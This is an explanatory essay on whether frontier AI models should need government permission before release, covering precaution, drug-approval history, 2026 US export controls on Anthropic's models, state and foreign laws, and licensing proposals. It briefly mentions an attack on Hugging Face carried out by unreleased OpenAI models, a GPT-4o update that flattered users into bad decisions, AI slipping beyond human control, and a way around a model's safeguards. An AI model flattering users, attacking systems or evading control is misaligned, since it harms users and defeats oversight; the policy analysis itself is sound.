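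Thierer accepts that precaution can make sense when a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He and his critics therefore disagree mostly about who has to show whether a product could cause such harm. Under his rule, whoever wants to restrict the product has to prove that it could, and they may have little evidence early on.

### Evidence that comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

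The dilemma is a problem for Thierer's plan to fix problems after they appear, because by then it may be too late. But it is also a problem for permission regimes, because the regulator has to decide when there is least evidence. Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. A limited trial follows the same principle, because a company can withdraw a product from 10,000 users more easily than from the whole population.

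Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) model the problem formally in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. When two companies merge, a regulator learns the effect on customers only afterwards, when separating the companies again would be costly. In their model, the regulator should, under some conditions, promise beforehand not to reopen its decision.

Evidence of harm can emerge long after a regulator approves a drug. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages, with the FDA's approval. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who had been exposed to it in the womb, often 15 to 20 years earlier. No realistic trial would have lasted long enough to detect this.

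A requirement to prove that the drug DES worked could have protected many of the people it harmed. A 1953 trial in Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, so pregnant women were taking an unknown risk for no benefit. Congress added such a requirement in 1962, but the FDA was slow to apply it to medicines already on sale, and doctors kept prescribing DES in pregnancy for another nine years.

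## Should frontier AI need permission

Unlike drug companies, AI companies don't have to prove anything to an American agency before they release a product. Yet in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for weeks, using powers Congress created to control exports. Governments can already interfere with releases, so much of the argument is about whether they should do so under rules written for that purpose.

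### Who can stop a release today

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but does not have to. The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

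Trump put off signing a broader version of the order in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order's licensing clause bars officials only from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence. Congress could still create one, and an agency could still rely on an older law to require one.

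Ten days later the Commerce Department did that. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

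In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal safeguards, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The auditor can report problems but cannot forbid a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signers did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

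California and New York have passed disclosure laws. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot stop a launch. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

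California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although they would have made the first judgement of that risk themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states, too, the strictest approaches failed and more moderate ones became law.

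A company can comply with a disclosure law without revealing how it makes decisions. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 but uses its Responsible Scaling Policy for its actual decisions. He expects a company determined to game a required risk report could do so without much difficulty.

Developers of the most capable AI models do not need the European Union's approval to release them, but they must assess and reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to have experts test a model and, once it has been released, require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

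China comes closest to a permission regime. Since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, they wait for clearance before launching. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those they sample. Many of the questions concern political content, so the process is better suited to catching criticism of the Communist Party than dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a hospital. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

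### From licences to a ban

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early case for stronger rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. They wanted governments to set and enforce safety standards and to make developers register and report what they are doing. The enforcement options they described ranged from letting developers certify themselves to requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and favour large companies.

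Cole Salvador developed the licensing option in *Certified Safe* (2024), borrowing from the regulation of medicines and aircraft. His scheme covers only the largest AI projects. Developers need approval before a very large training run and again before release, and the regulator keeps monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador listed five difficulties: developers might release without permission, nobody has settled what standard a model must meet, experiments on models are unreliable, the regulator needs a way to clear obviously safe models early, and the process could become burdensome.

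Anthropic (2026) proposed lighter rules in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. They would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also hire an independent evaluator to review its risk report and publish an opinion.

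A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

1. The company has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models until it corrects the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency could therefore block a release, but the company wouldn't need permission to launch.

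One of the optional limits on the agency that Anthropic offers lawmakers would weaken the scheme considerably. It would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If government experts thought a model dangerous but the company and its evaluator both called it safe, the agency could block the model only if it showed that the evaluator was unfit or had seen too little. The result could then depend on who picked the evaluator. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Lawmakers who adopt the limit would also need that remedy.

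By October Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relied on a report by Politico. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

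These thresholds measure how large a harm could be, but whether to release also depends on how likely that harm is. Suppose a release would bring $10 billion of benefit if it went well. By the earlier formula, B/(B + H), it is worthwhile at any risk below about 83% if the possible harm is $2 billion, but only below about 1% if the possible harm is $1 trillion. Both harms exceed the $1 billion threshold. What probability counts as a "risk" is a value judgement, and if the law did not settle it, agency officials or judges would have to.

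Other American proposals use similar numbers. In June the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in the US House of Representatives in July. Its emergency powers apply only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

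A threshold tied to one incident leaves out harm that builds up in small amounts. Even if the GPT-4o update that flattered its users had led thousands of them into bad decisions, no single incident would have met the threshold. Lawmakers may reasonably want to leave such harm to lawsuits and consumer law, since a regulator that could halt a release over any diffuse harm would have enormous power.

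### Blocking training and internal use

A check at launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not launched the models that carried it out. Amodei addresses this problem in his November 2026 essay. Two of his five principles, on risk assessments and embedded evaluators, mainly concern information. The other three would let governments stop things.

Under the rules Anthropic's CEO proposes in an essay, government agencies or testers they license would have to test frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could use a clear procedure to block its training or internal use as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' Japanese account, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They could also block models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted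 in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The remaining principle is a waiting period. A company that had trained a much more capable model would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. A company that needs 120 days to get from one model to the next can produce about three generations a year, but an extra 90 days each time would reduce that to fewer than two. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

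The case for having an outsider make this decision grew stronger in November. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR measured something narrower, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, is currently the only party that can decide whether it has been crossed.

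Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would spare a regulator from weighing each model's benefits against its risks, but someone would still have to decide which models it covers before a company builds them, since the harm might come during training. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears an authoritarian state would build superintelligence first.

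| Proposal | What triggers it | Who tests | Who decides | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Capabilities that could seriously endanger the public | Developer, with outside experts | Left open, up to a licensing authority | Left open |
| Salvador | The largest AI projects | Experiments have to satisfy the regulator | Regulator, before training and before release | Developer has to wait |
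| Anthropic's framework | Size of the company and of the training run | Developer and an independent evaluator | Agency, perhaps only through a court | Developer can release |
| Amodei's principles | Models at or near the frontier, including in training and internal use | Agency or testers it licenses | Agency | The 60–90 day wait ends unless the agency extends it |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | No safety test could earn an exception | Congress, in advance | No review to wait for |

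### When the reviewer is late

The last column matters because a new regulator will probably be late. Suppose that 15 models a year need a review and the agency can finish 10. If developers must wait for approval, the queue grows by five models a year, and after three years the delay for a new model is 18 months. If developers can release once a deadline passes, the queue disappears, but a third of the models are released without a finished review.

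The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a problem in a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a model's release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every frontier model on time.

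Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected by a deadline. Congress removed the deadline that year and made companies wait for approval. Peltzman's figures suggest that waiting is expensive, but the right default for AI depends on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A reviewer who finds a problem after the release can still prevent most of the harm from such a model, so it makes sense to let the release go ahead without approval. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that plans to publish them should wait for approval.

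Lawmakers could also choose a default between the two. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model to a limited number of customers until the review was complete. The developer would earn some money and the agency would gain evidence from real use. This would resemble the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, and it would give neither side much reason to delay.

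### Protection for the biggest companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it and hurt start-ups. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it is a serious objection. A $20 million review would cost 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The newsletter writer saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, grants that safety rules can protect big companies from smaller rivals, but finds it stranger to leave release decisions entirely to a company's own judgement.

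Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups, since the rules apply only to companies with large revenue or research spending. A company just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage, though a government could reduce this by charging for reviews in proportion to revenue. The exemption would also cover a small company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

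Two of Amodei's other positions fit poorly with Sacks's accusation. An established company that wanted protection would probably ask for one national law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Lotz reported that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei also wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

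Anthropic may still gain from rules that resemble what it already does. Its motives matter less than whether the rules are good, and lawmakers can judge the rules without trusting Anthropic. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside the company. If the rules clearly favored large AI companies, more of those companies would probably welcome them.

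### Immature tests and scarce experts

Sceptics also argue that nobody can yet test a frontier model well enough to justify refusing permission to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to rely on judgement where their tests were inconclusive, and a regulator with the same tests would have the same difficulty.

But a company that releases a model also relies on these tests. If they are too weak to justify a regulator blocking the release, they are also too weak to justify the developer going ahead. The objection is really about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

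Even a poor test can be useful when the possible harm is large. If 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, a test that flags 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones will flag 6 dangerous models and 18 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 6 | 4 |
| Safe models | 18 | 72 |

Refusing every flagged model means giving up the benefits of 18 safe ones to avoid the harm from 6 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than three times as much harm as a safe one does good. For a possible catastrophe, the harm might be hundreds of times greater than the good. For a chatbot that sometimes gives bad recipes, it would fall below that threshold, and the regulator should let the model through. When tests are weak, a power limited to catastrophic risks is therefore easier to justify than a general requirement for approval. A regulator can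 also delay a flagged model while it runs better tests, which sacrifices much less than refusing it for good.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. The companies need the same people, and governments rarely match the salaries companies offer. Fees could pay for more reviewers, as they did at the FDA, and an agency can license outside testers, as Amodei proposes. But few organisations are qualified, so the testers might depend on the companies for most of their work. The agency would need at least enough experts of its own to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

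A regulator could start with a narrow job. The draft bill covers only three kinds of threat, and few companies would meet Anthropic's criteria. Reviewing those companies for those threats takes far fewer people than reviewing every AI product, though each review may be extremely difficult.

### Models from other countries

A US law that can stop an American company from releasing a model cannot stop a Chinese company from putting one online for anyone to download. Trump gave a similar reason for postponing the executive order in May. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of" America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

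Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it held back the company's research by the same amount. A review before release need not do so, because the company can keep training its next model while the agency examines the finished one. It loses sales but little technical progress. The waiting period for automated research, however, exists to slow development, so the argument about China counts more heavily against Amodei's speed limit than against a power to refuse release.

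A refusal is also worth something even if a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model a year later, because hospitals and software companies would have that time to fix the flaws such models can exploit. The June executive order provides for this kind of head start by letting the government and developers choose trusted partners for early access. It also directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools. If nobody fixes the flaws in that time, the refusal only postpones the harm.

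The EU can require any company to withdraw a model from its market, wherever the company is based, and the United States could do the same. Such powers matter to foreign companies that sell access to their models, because those companies need customers. But neither the EU nor the United States could do much about weights that people have already downloaded. For models with downloadable weights, a permission regime would work properly only if the few countries able to build them had similar rules.

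### Refusals without reasons

Another fear is that officials would arbitrarily use a power to refuse releases, and the events of June 2026 are the best evidence for it. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the order disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models.

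The government may have had a good reason. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous if users can remove its safeguards, and Anthropic had an interest in calling the weakness narrow. But without a published reason, outsiders could not tell a sound safety decision from a political one.

The legal basis was also unusual. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. The department relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet required a licence for every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

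On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best products will find such a request hard to refuse. The voluntary system therefore already involved some compulsion, without a published standard, a deadline or a clear right of appeal. Before any of this happened, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had described the June order as "voluntary in form" but with a substantial structure for government review.

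Officials can act arbitrarily even without a permission law, which weakens the objection to having one. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons, treat equally capable models alike and defend each refusal in court. Anthropic suggests safeguards of this kind, including temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. But a government determined to punish a company could still use its existing export powers unless Congress limited them in the same act.

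### Free speech and the limits of federal power

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* that a state film censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, then either allow the film or go to court and prove its case. If courts treated the release of an AI model as speech, they would probably strike down a scheme that let an agency delay its decision indefinitely. Anthropic's option of making the agency go to court would have a better chance of being upheld.

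Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the government insisted that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that computer source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

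Two years later another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked films on DVD. The court agreed that code can be speech, but allowed the restriction because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. That reasoning would help a government block a model for its ability to attack hospitals, but not for the political opinions in its output, which is another reason for a law to name the dangers it covers.

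People read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a frontier model's weights that way. Courts might therefore give published weights less free-speech protection than source code. They might also treat a service that runs on a company's own computers differently from either. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

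A president also cannot create a licence that no statute allows. The Supreme Court has held that agencies need clear authority from Congress before they make rules of vast economic and political importance, and a rule requiring a permit for every frontier model would very likely qualify. States have more freedom to regulate products sold within their borders, but Congress can override their laws.

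A national permission regime therefore needs an act of Congress. In September, Semafor reported that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a realistic chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses in January. Their leaders have joined calls for a law, which Trump has dismissed. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
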